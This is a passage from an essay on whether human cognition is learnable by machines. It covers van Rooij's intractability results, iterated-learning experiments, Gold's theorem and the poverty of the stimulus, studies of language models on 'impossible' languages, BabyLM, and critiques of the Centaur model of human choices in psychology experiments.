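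They define the task as finding a mind of the required type whose average score is high enough, given a set of situations, the available actions and a score for how good each action is in each situation. They prove that this is NP-hard for toolboxes, for modular minds and for a third type, which weighs the quality of a decision against the effort of thinking about it. The proofs are reductions from the problem of choosing triples from a list so that every item appears in exactly one chosen triple.

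In contrast, a mind that compares every possible action and picks the best is easy to evolve, because one fixed program works in every environment, but running this program is intractable. Rich and colleagues conclude that the theories have only moved the difficulty from thinking to evolution. They add that the limits on efficient computation also apply to evolution, because mutation and selection are a randomised search, and that cultural evolution does not remove these limits.

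These results are also worst-case results. They cover every possible set of situations and scores, while our ancestors lived in one particular world. Rich and colleagues appear to accept this. They would bet that evolution did only part of the work and left minds to configure their own strategies. They also cite earlier research suggesting that the world must be somehow "friendly", tending to present tasks that can be solved. Such a world has favourable structure, which is close to what Guerzhoy's objection needs. Van Rooij and her co-authors arrive at this idea while trying to explain how intelligence is possible at all, and they present it as a direction for research, not yet an explanation.

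### Languages that people can pass on

Cultural transmission may provide some of the structure that the genome argument leaves out. People learn their language and most of their skills from others, usually from a limited number of examples. If learners can't acquire part of a language from these examples, they will change or drop it. Parts that survive many generations should therefore be easy for people to learn. Researchers study this process, called *iterated learning*, by making each person's output the next person's training data.

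In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published an experiment with an invented language that had names for 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. At first the names were random strings of syllables. Each participant studied the names of about half the pictures and then had to name all of them, including those they had never seen. The next participant studied some of these answers, and so on through ten people.

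The first participants could only guess the names of new pictures. Later ones made far fewer mistakes because the language had changed. In one chain, a single word, *tuge*, came to mean anything that moved horizontally. Such languages were easy to learn but not very useful, since most pictures shared a name with others. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers removed duplicate names from the material each person studied. Some languages then developed a system, though none of the participants had set out to design one. In one language, the beginning of a word indicated the colour and the ending indicated the movement, so a learner could work out the name of a picture from its parts.

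Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a theorem about such chains. If all learners start with the same prior, and each adopts a language with a probability equal to how likely it is given the prior and the data, then in the long run the chain produces each language with its prior probability, whatever the first language was. For example, suppose the prior gives a regular language a probability of 80% and an irregular one 20%, and what learners hear points to the speaker's actual language 90% of the time. A learner then adopts the regular language with a probability of 37% if the speaker uses the irregular one, and 91% if the speaker uses the regular one. Of the chains that start with the irregular language, 37% use the regular one after one generation, 57% after two, and eventually 80%.

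Griffiths and Kalish also tested this with Stephan Lewandowsky, using functions instead of languages. People learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and each person's guesses became the next person's examples. Some chains started with a falling line, some with a curve and some with random pairs, but most ended with a rising straight line.

This argument has an important advantage over the one from the genome: because people learn these skills within a lifetime, it is evidence about computing time as well as the number of examples. But parts of a culture can survive for reasons other than being easy to learn. English has kept the irregular past tense "went" because people use it so often that everyone learns it, and students spend a decade learning surgery because it is valuable. Writing also preserves more than any individual could learn. Nobody teaches infants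 to see or to recognise a voice, so cultural transmission can't explain why those abilities would be learnable.

### Short lives and small brains

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) explains much of human intelligence through three limits. People have little time, a fixed amount of computing power, and no direct way to copy one brain's contents into another. A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech.

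Limited computing power favours solutions with reusable parts. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little overall pattern, and listing them would take a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side first. A short booklet can explain the whole method. Limited working memory, which Griffiths doesn't include among his three limits, has the same effect, because people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once and have to work in small steps.

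Limits on communication add to this. People can't copy their knowledge directly, so they teach, write and divide up their work. Griffiths cites the suggestion that language is built from reusable parts because people have limited time to pass on what they know.

These limits exclude far too little to show that human behaviour is learnable. They rule out a mind that relies on a gigantic table of unrelated answers. The tractable cognition thesis has a similar effect, and van Rooij and Kwisthout apply its requirement even to explanations which claim only that people act "as if" they were computing the best choice. But the limits still allow a mind that uses a short secret key, because pseudorandom functions are quick to compute and consist of many small steps. The more helpful evidence is that people choose intermediate goals that make sense on their own and often write them down.

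People learn from very little data. Griffiths points out that this requires strong inductive biases towards the right answers. Rapid human learning may therefore show how well people's biases suit the task, and a machine without those biases might find the same task very hard.

### Whether machines can learn what people can

This objection applies to all four arguments. They suggest that human abilities are easy for evolution or human learners to acquire, but a machine may have different biases. Whether a structure helps depends on the learner. Staircase structure, for example, helps neural networks but not some older methods.

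*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes some biases that people have from early on. Infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer that the character is trying to get rewards and avoid harm, and can then work out which objects are good and which are bad. A machine without these expectations would have to learn them first. Lake and colleagues were describing the machines of 2016, and thought future networks could have such biases built in or learn them from related tasks.

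*Metalearning* is one way to learn a bias. An inner loop trains a network briefly on each of many tasks, and an outer loop adjusts the network's initial weights to reduce the total error after this training. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. Engineers could in principle use metalearning to give a machine human-like biases, but they would need suitable tasks, and the results of Rich and colleagues suggest that the search for such biases may be intractable in the worst case.

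Zador is more pessimistic about machines that are unlike brains. He thinks what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured like a brain can match it. He compares other machines to aeroplanes, which fly faster than birds but can't dive to catch a fish. His examples make this plausible but don't prove it, and an engineer could produce the same behaviour with a different structure.

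In theory, some human behavior could be impossible for machines to learn efficiently. Suppose every human genome contained the same 128-bit key, and brains used it in a pseudorandom function to choose between equally good words. Children would still learn to talk easily and pass the language on, but no efficient learner without the key could predict the choices, however many conversations it studied. The genome would still be small and human lives still short, so those facts alone can't rule this out.

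Evolution gives us some reason to doubt that human choices depend on such a key. Changing one bit of the key would change about half of the choices, so a child with such a mutation would speak very differently from everyone else. Small improvements could hardly produce such an arrangement, which has no obvious benefit. Real human biases, such as the preference for straight lines in the experiment with the bars, look much more ordinary.

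If human biases are ordinary but different from a machine's, the size of the genome suggests a limit on how many extra examples the machine needs. The inborn biases can be described in 6.2 billion bits plus the length of a program that simulates development. For a learner with a simplicity prior, they therefore add at most that much to the length of the target's description, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to that length. No similar limit is known for the computing time needed to find them.

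## What the dispute over learning language shows

Linguists have argued about a similar theorem since 1967, when E. Mark Gold proved that for certain broad classes of languages, no learner can identify every member from example sentences alone. Because children learn to speak anyway, many linguists concluded that children start with restrictions on what a language can be.

### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner hears sentences of the target language one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and eventually hears every one. After each sentence, the learner names a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. The learner has unlimited time and computing power, and doesn't have to know when it has succeeded. But nobody tells it which strings of words are not sentences.

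Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose the infinite language consists of "It is good", "It is very good", "It is very very good" and so on, and suppose a learner succeeds on every finite language. We repeat "It is good" until the learner names the language that contains only this sentence, which it must eventually do because that might be the whole language. Then we add "It is very good" and repeat both sentences until the learner names the language that contains only these two, and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its answer, so it fails on that language.

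A bolder learner could guess that the language is infinite after hearing three sentences. But if the language has only those three sentences, the learner will never hear anything that corrects the mistake.

The theorem applies to most of the classes that linguists and computer scientists studied at the time. The languages that finite automata recognise, for example, include all finite languages and many infinite ones. Gold suggested three ways children might avoid the problem. There may be far fewer possible human languages than these classes contain, children may receive corrections that researchers haven't noticed, or the order in which they hear sentences may help them.

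Noam Chomsky and his followers developed the first idea. In a version Chomsky proposed in 1981, all human languages share a fixed set of principles and differ only in how some switches are set, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. Thirty yes/no switches would allow about a billion languages. Gold's barrier disappears for any such finite list, even if every language on it is infinite. The learner can always guess a language on the list that contains every sentence heard so far, choosing one that has no smaller language inside it that also contains them all. Any language that lacks a sentence of the target language is eventually ruled out when the learner hears that sentence. The remaining languages all contain the target, so the target is the smallest of them, and the learner guesses it from then on.

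Chomsky also argued from particular rules of grammar. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child might infer the rule "move the first *is*", but this rule turns "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into phrases. Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish between the two rules, yet they choose the right one. Linguists call this type of argument the *poverty of the stimulus*. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children made various mistakes, but never the one that the simpler rule predicts. Other linguists dispute how rarely children hear sentences that distinguish between the rules.

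Unlike Gold's theorem, this argument is about the actual target and the data children get. If Chomsky is right about the data, children must have a bias towards rules based on phrases, but the bias need not be specific to language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments on this question. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older type of language model, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on phrases. The data therefore don't have to rule out the wrong rule if the learner and its training favour the right one.

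### Sentences that arrive at random

Gold's proof needs an opponent who watches the learner and picks sentences to mislead it, which parents don't do. In 1969, James Horning assumed instead that sentences arrive at random from a grammar that assigns each one a probability, and he gave simpler grammars more weight in advance. He proved that, for a broad class of such grammars, a learner will find a correct one with probability 1 without ever being told which strings are not sentences.

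The learner can now treat the absence of certain sentences as evidence. Suppose that in the infinite language half the sentences have no "very", a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. The probability that 1,000 random sentences all have at most two is (7/8)^1000, or about 10^(−58). A learner that has heard 1,000 sentences, none with more than two, can therefore rule out the infinite language with these frequencies.

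Angluin showed in 1988, however, that drawing sentences at random doesn't remove Gold's barrier if the sentences can have any frequencies. The barrier does disappear if the learner can assume that the frequencies come from a suitable family that a program can compute.

In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved a more general result about a learner with a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. If some program generates the sentences, the learner's total expected prediction error stays finite even over an endless stream of them, so the average error per word shrinks to zero. The limit on the total error is proportional to the length of the shortest such program. So in principle, a learner can learn a language from sentences alone, without an inborn grammar.

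This result is about information, though, and Chater and Vitányi's learner is not computable. Horning's method is computable, but it searches through grammars one by one, which takes far too long for a realistic one. If RSA is secure, even finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, so random sentences don't remove the computational obstacle that the Ingenia Theorem is about. Explaining how children learn in a feasible amount of time still requires some favourable structure in human languages.

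### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

If children's biases exclude some languages, a machine without those biases might learn the excluded languages as well as the others. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They cited only one experiment, by Mitchell and Bowers in 2020, in which recurrent networks learned unnatural versions of English, including one with partly reversed sentences.

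In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on GPT-2, a small language model. They made each test language by applying a fixed procedure to every sentence in BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words of English meant to approximate what a child hears. In the first group of languages, the tokens were shuffled. The most extreme version put each sentence into a new random order, another used one fixed order for all sentences of the same length, and milder ones rearranged tokens only within windows of three, five or ten. In a second group, all or part of each sentence ran backwards. In a third, a marker for singular or plural came four tokens or four words after the verb instead of directly after it, so the grammar required counting.

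The researchers trained five new models on each language and measured their *perplexity* during training. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. After about 500 of 3,000 training steps, the languages differed clearly in perplexity. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles for each length, and then the windows from largest to smallest. Ordinary English was easiest throughout. The reversed languages came much closer to English than the shuffled ones did, and the counting languages differed from it only slightly.

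Kallini and colleagues also tested the models by replacing their internal activity for a singular subject with their activity for a plural one. If a model has learned agreement, its prediction of the marker should switch to plural. When the marker directly followed the verb, the prediction switched almost every time after about 1,500 training steps. Models trained on the counting languages developed the same mechanism, but more slowly.

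They think GPT-2 has a bias towards *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. This fits the window results, since larger windows move related words further apart. It also fits Cagnetta and colleagues' finding that models learn short-range connections in text before long-range ones.

Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment doesn't compare counting rules with rules based on phrases. A rule that places a marker right after the verb is as easy to describe by word order as one that places it four words later. The models may have learned the first rule more easily only because the distance is shorter. So the experiment doesn't show that phrase-based rules, which Chomsky considers essential to human language, are easier for the models to learn.

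### Attempts to repeat the result

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, ran similar tests in twelve languages, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. In eleven of them, GPT-2 had a lower average perplexity on the real language than on any of its shuffled or reversed versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But the real languages as a group were not easier than the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic, for example, were harder for GPT-2 than English shuffled in windows of three.

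Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, came to the opposite conclusion. They altered each of nine languages in six ways, and GPT-2 did better on the real language than on the altered version in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In most cases the two learning curves were almost identical. In seven of the nine languages, GPT-2 even did slightly better when the first and third words of every sentence changed places.

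The teams prepared their text differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kallini and colleagues used tokens that can be fragments of words, so "bookshelf" became three pieces, which a shuffle could scatter across the sentence. Yang and colleagues used similar tokens, but Ziv and colleagues split text only at spaces, so their shuffles kept words whole. They also used different training settings. They acknowledge that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that a real bias against impossible languages shouldn't depend on them. This is a reasonable objection to using learning curves as evidence about the human mind.

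Later experiments haven't settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports that models learn natural and impossible languages differently. But in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the differences shrink in larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on the matching version of English.

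| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

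Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the large models they used, Llama and Qwen, had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they may have learned to convert the altered sentences back into English, which is much easier than learning a new language. Qwen's average perplexity on random shuffles was also surprisingly low, at 3.44. Ten different tokens can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so even someone who knew which ten tokens a randomly shuffled sentence contained would have a perplexity of at least 4.5 on it. The average probably includes very short sentences or other easily predicted material, in which case the percentages may understate the differences.

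### Where the argument stands

In 2025, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted an article by Futrell and Mahowald arguing that language models can teach linguists something about human language. The impossible languages were a main topic of the commentaries on it.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that several altered languages in the study by Kallini and colleagues were almost as easy for language models to learn as English. The hard ones were either random or, in effect, a different scrambled language for each sentence length. Bowers and Mitchell aren't surprised that models struggle with these, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner does badly on something. They think the models' success on other impossible languages shows that the models lack human biases. Chemla and Nefdt (2024),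 in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, had likewise remarked that models designed for human languages can be expected to prefer them.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language in that study was harder than English, though some only slightly. They also question whether people are as restricted as Chomsky's argument requires. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real Italian rules and invented rules that involve counting words. The volunteers learned both about equally fast and well. Futrell and Mahowald think models have many soft biases, which make some languages easier to learn without excluding others, and that human biases may be similar. Some could be inborn, and some could be useful for much more than language.

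Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, want to use language models' successes and failures to design better models. For example, many models can recall every word of a long text, and a more limited memory might make them prefer connections between nearby words as strongly as people do.

Whether models have human biases is a different question from whether they can learn human language. If Bowers and Mitchell are right, GPT-2 can learn English and also several languages that people supposedly can't. That would count against GPT-2 as a theory of the human mind, but it is not evidence that English is hard to learn. Chomsky's complaint that models learn too much is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't learn human language.

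However, these experiments provide little evidence about arbitrary functions. All the altered languages are still made from English sentences, and even a random shuffle preserves which words occur together. None hides its regularities as a cipher does. The experiments do show that making text less local makes it harder for a network to learn, at least in some set-ups.

### Learning from as few words as a child

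Bowers and Mitchell also object that language models need far more text than children do. A child hears at most about 100 million words while learning to speak, whereas Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many. A network that can learn grammar only from that much text may still lack the biases that make language easy for children.

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that started in 2023, tests how well networks learn language from at most 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a stricter version. One test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". According to the organisers' report on the first round, the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, mainly because of a better network design. Many teams tried giving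 their models easier text first, as parents might, but this rarely helped much.

These results suggest that a network can learn a lot of English grammar from a child-sized amount of text without an inborn grammar. They don't show that it learns as children do. The winning models read the same text many times, and some of that text came from books and Wikipedia. Children can also see what people are talking about and get answers to their questions. Futrell and Mahowald say it would also be informative to find structures that can't be learned from a human-sized amount of data. They estimate that training a small model at home for such an experiment costs about 36 cents in electricity.

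Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths tried to build a more human-like bias directly into a neural network. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, they started with a prior over simple artificial languages, built from operations such as joining and repeating pieces. They used metalearning on many languages drawn from this prior to prepare the network to learn a new one from a few examples. The network then learned artificial languages about as quickly as a method that uses the prior explicitly, and much faster than an ordinary network. Unlike the explicit method, it could also learn from millions of words of real English.

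The improvement on English was small. Bowers argues that this prior doesn't make language models much more data-efficient, and Bowers and Mitchell cite this as further evidence that something is missing. The experiment shows that engineers can transfer a known bias into a network. But McCoy and Griffiths had to choose the prior themselves, and a prior over simple artificial languages may leave out most of what helps children learn English.

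### What arguments against language models claim

Disputes like this one often mix claims about what a model can compute with claims about what it can learn. In his survey, Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the limit they invoke:

- **Computability:** no ordinary computer could produce human-level language.
- **Complexity:** a computer could produce it, but not in a feasible amount of time.
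- **Learnability:** a fast enough program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data.
- **Representation:** language models can't express such a program, whatever their training.
- **Category error:** human-level language isn't a computation at all.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to claim something stronger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack a model of the world. But a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions, presumably including a model of the world, so the question is whether training on text would produce one. Judea Pearl claims that such systems can't reason about the effects of actions, and Guerzhoy interprets this claim in the same way.

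His category combines two obstacles, either of which can occur without the other. He defines it by the amount of data, but he also includes the Ingenia Theorem, which is about computing time.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull make several types of argument in their essay. Guerzhoy reads their claim that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking as a category-error argument. Supporting that argument would require showing that moral thinking isn't a computation, which no theorem about learning does.

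The essay also predicts that models may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about representation, so its defenders would have to show that no language model of practical size can compute the right reading. Such a limit seems unlikely, because a short rule covers the case. If "talk to" has no object, John is the person others would talk to, but if it has one, as in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking. Anyone who claims instead that models can't learn this rule would have to show that text contains too little evidence for it, or that no feasible learner could extract that evidence.

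Guerzhoy thinks the essay's remark that children learn quickly from "minuscule data" may be a learnability argument, in which children's inborn structure lets them learn a language that models can't. Gold's theorem doesn't support this conclusion, since it concerns classes of languages far broader than the set of human languages. The speed of children's learning shows that they have suitable biases, but engineers can give a model many thousands of times as much text. The argument would have to show that even that much text isn't enough to learn English, or that some part of English depends on a bias that no feasible training could replace.

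In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 had incorrectly continued the words "Three plus five equals". They predicted that any model trained only on text would fail at this problem, because such a model has no connection to the world that the words describe. Guerzhoy interprets this as a learnability argument, since a model with unlimited text might not need that connection. The larger GPT-3, which appeared the same year, could do such sums.

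A model could memorise all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, so getting one right proves little. There are about 8 × 10^15 pairs of eight-digit numbers, far too many to memorise, yet the model that Nye and colleagues trained on worked steps learned to add them reliably. Guerzhoy also cites 2023 work in which Lee and colleagues taught arithmetic to small transformers.

Guerzhoy suspects that the prediction came from comparing language models with *n-gram models*, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding ones. These models can't add numbers of arbitrary length. But to show that addition is unlearnable from text, Bender and Koller would have needed to consider addition itself, which follows a short rule that schoolbooks explain digit by digit. Anyone making a similar prediction about another ability would have to show that text lacks the evidence for it, or contains the evidence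 only in a form that no feasible learner can use.

Bender and Koller also claim that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, even in principle. Guerzhoy treats this as a category-error argument, so a model's success at arithmetic doesn't refute it. If producing the right words isn't enough for understanding, the claim could be true even of a model that used language exactly as people do.

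## What systems trained on human data show

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that every existing AI system fails even the theorem's low standard, which is to be slightly more likely than a random choice to do something a person might do. We can check this for language models, because any text records which words people wrote after which others.

### Beating chance at the next word

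In this example, the situation is the beginning of a text and the behaviour is the next word. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and ten of them could naturally follow "She poured herself a cup of", a program that picks words at random has a 10/50,000, or 0.02%, chance of picking one of the ten.

OpenAI reported in 2019 that the largest version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 17.5 per word on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual words. An ordinary average is never lower than a geometric mean, so if the model picks words at random in proportion to its own predictions, it will pick the author's word at least 1/17.5 of the time, or 5.7%. This is almost 300 times the chance level in the example, even though "tea" counts as a failure when the author wrote "coffee". The larger GPT-3 correctly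 guessed the last word of 76% of the passages in LAMBADA, a test made up of passages whose last word people can work out from the context.

Language models therefore far exceed the standard for texts of ordinary length. Meeting the standard is not impressive, since a program that never produces any words can do it too, but it contradicts the claim that existing systems fail. Van Rooij and colleagues can't object that the test covers only words, because they apply their theorem to language by itself.

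The theorem is about what happens as situations grow, though, so results for situations of one length can't confirm or refute it. Suppose a program beats chance by five percentage points when situations are 1,000 bits long. If this margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length in bits, it is still half a percentage point at 100,000 bits, and the program meets the standard. If the margin halves with every additional 1,000 bits, it falls to about 8 × 10^(−30) percentage points at that length, and the program fails.

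Measurements at several sizes are more informative. For text, the results seem favorable, because models usually predict the next word better as the preceding text gets longer. But no finite set of measurements can show what happens as n grows without limit, and a longer text isn't always a more complex situation.

The prediction that AI systems will always be wrong in exponentially many situations is also weaker than it sounds, because a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be right in almost all of them. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, situations of 100 bits. A program that is right in 99.9999% of them is still wrong in about 10^24, and this number doubles with every additional bit.

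The formal standard also ignores how often people make each choice. When participants in an experiment choose between two slot machines, some pick one and some pick the other, so under this standard every program's choices count as human-like and no program can beat chance. Psychologists instead measure the probability a model assigned in advance to the choice a person made.

### A model of choices in psychology experiments

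*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts such choices. The researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a data set that describes 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as picking slot machines, forecasting the weather from tarot cards and naming the odd one out of three objects. Each record follows one participant through a session and includes the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and often its result. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained new ones that they added, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training took about five days on a single processor.

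Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with *cognitive models*, which are formulas psychologists have devised for particular tasks. The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

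| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

In the second test, participants travelled by magic carpet, while Psych-101 has only a version with spaceships. Psych-101 has experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It also has no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in familiar experiments in all but one case.

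The comparison with cognitive models somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to some of a person's choices and then predict that person's other choices, whereas here the models had to predict the choices of people they hadn't been fitted to. This doesn't affect the comparison with Llama, where Centaur's lead shows that a network can learn regularities in people's choices in a few days, at least if it has already learned from a great deal of text.

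### Whether Centaur learned the tasks

A model could predict a person's choices from their earlier ones and ignore the task. For example, someone who has pressed the same button ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the button does. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur still outperformed cognitive models when they removed all information about the task. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models when the researchers removed the participants' earlier choices.

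Liu and Ding ran similar tests in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they removed everything from the prompt except the list of choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four. They also tried replacing the task instructions with an instruction to output the letter J every time. Centaur instead continued to predict the participants' real choices, and did so better than the cognitive models on all four tasks.

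Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. But in the rest of the record, participants were still plainly not pressing J every time, and Centaur is meant to predict what those participants do. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it must use some of the information about the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the same suspicion more thoroughly, though not on Centaur itself. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then removed parts of the text and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived. A model's error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the error is E with the full text and E′ with the altered text, and there are k options, the surviving share is

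(ln k − E′) / (ln k − E).

Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing, averaged over eight models and 27 experiments. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the results of their choices with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", the share fell to −12%, meaning the models did slightly worse than guessing. When the models were given only the earlier choices, it was −26%.

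These models clearly rely on what participants saw and what happened to them. However, a score worse than guessing suggests that the unfamiliar text disrupted the models' predictions. A model trained on lists of choices from the start might predict them much better, so the test doesn't show how well habits alone can predict choices.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds of two experiments. In one, participants repeatedly picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects. The order of the rounds carried no information, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling the rounds changed the predictions.

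They found that on familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur, and all fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best language model that had not trained on it. On eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen did. Much of what these models learn from Psych-101 therefore seems specific to the kinds of experiment it contains.

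Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They tested Centaur on a study in which participants predicted moves in simple economic games, made either by people or by an artificial agent with matching statistics. Like the human participants, Centaur was good at predicting people (64% correct) and poor at predicting the agent (35%). This is some evidence that it has learned more than general patterns in sequences.

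### Letting the model make its own choices

Predicting a person's next choice is much easier than acting like a person for a whole session. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 55 rounds and then another for 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that plays by this rule will never change machines.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People usually notice after several rounds and switch. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. Llama switched more clearly. The comparison choices came from a standard formula for learning, so this test didn't compare Centaur with people directly.

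They used human data for a second task, in which participants have either one or six free choices between two machines. People with six choices left explore more, because they can use what they learn in later choices. When Centaur played by itself, its choices did not show this difference. In earlier simulations of the same task by Binz and colleagues, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. Part of the disagreement may arise because a program can match people's earnings without choosing as they do, but the findings on exploration are harder to reconcile.

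In a third task, which is not in Psych-101, participants sort cards by a hidden rule that occasionally changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

Small lapses add up when a program acts by itself. If it is human-like in 99% of steps, and its lapses are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a lapse only 37% of the time. An odd choice may also lead to a situation that people rarely get into, so the training data contain few examples of it. The formal problem AI-by-Learning avoids this difficulty because its situations always come from the distribution of human behaviour. A program could therefore succeed at AI-by-Learning and still imitate a person poorly over a day.

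For some purposes, simulated participants may be good enough. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that designed experiments, used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each, and developed theories from the results. It reports that such theories can generalise to people, based on ten held-out experiments with human participants. These experiments involved choices between preset pairs of options, so they probably depended little on learning from one's own results, where Namazova and colleagues found the clearest problems.

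### Stricter tests of likeness

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI systems would look human-like in casual tests and fail rigorous ones. Several tests of Centaur fit this prediction. Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Critics quoted in a news article in *Science* (2025) said that it recalls far too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but a language model has access to every digit that fits in its input. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that Centaur behaves so implausibly because it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind.

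Psych-101 includes tests of memory for digits, so a good fit to its recorded sessions doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour outside them. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to estimate how long people took to make it. Their statistical model, which also allowed for differences between participants, accounted for 87% of the variation in reaction times, compared with 77% when they used the cognitive models' uncertainty. This doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour either, because a model can identify the choices that people make slowly without being slow itself.

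Laboratory tasks are also a small and unusual part of human behaviour. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes an experiment by Helbing and colleagues in which people moving around a virtual home remembered objects better when they came across them while searching for something than when they tried to memorise them. A model that learned how people memorise lists in a laboratory might therefore get ordinary memory wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim is about human behaviour in general, and even a perfect score on Psych-101 would provide little evidence about most of it.

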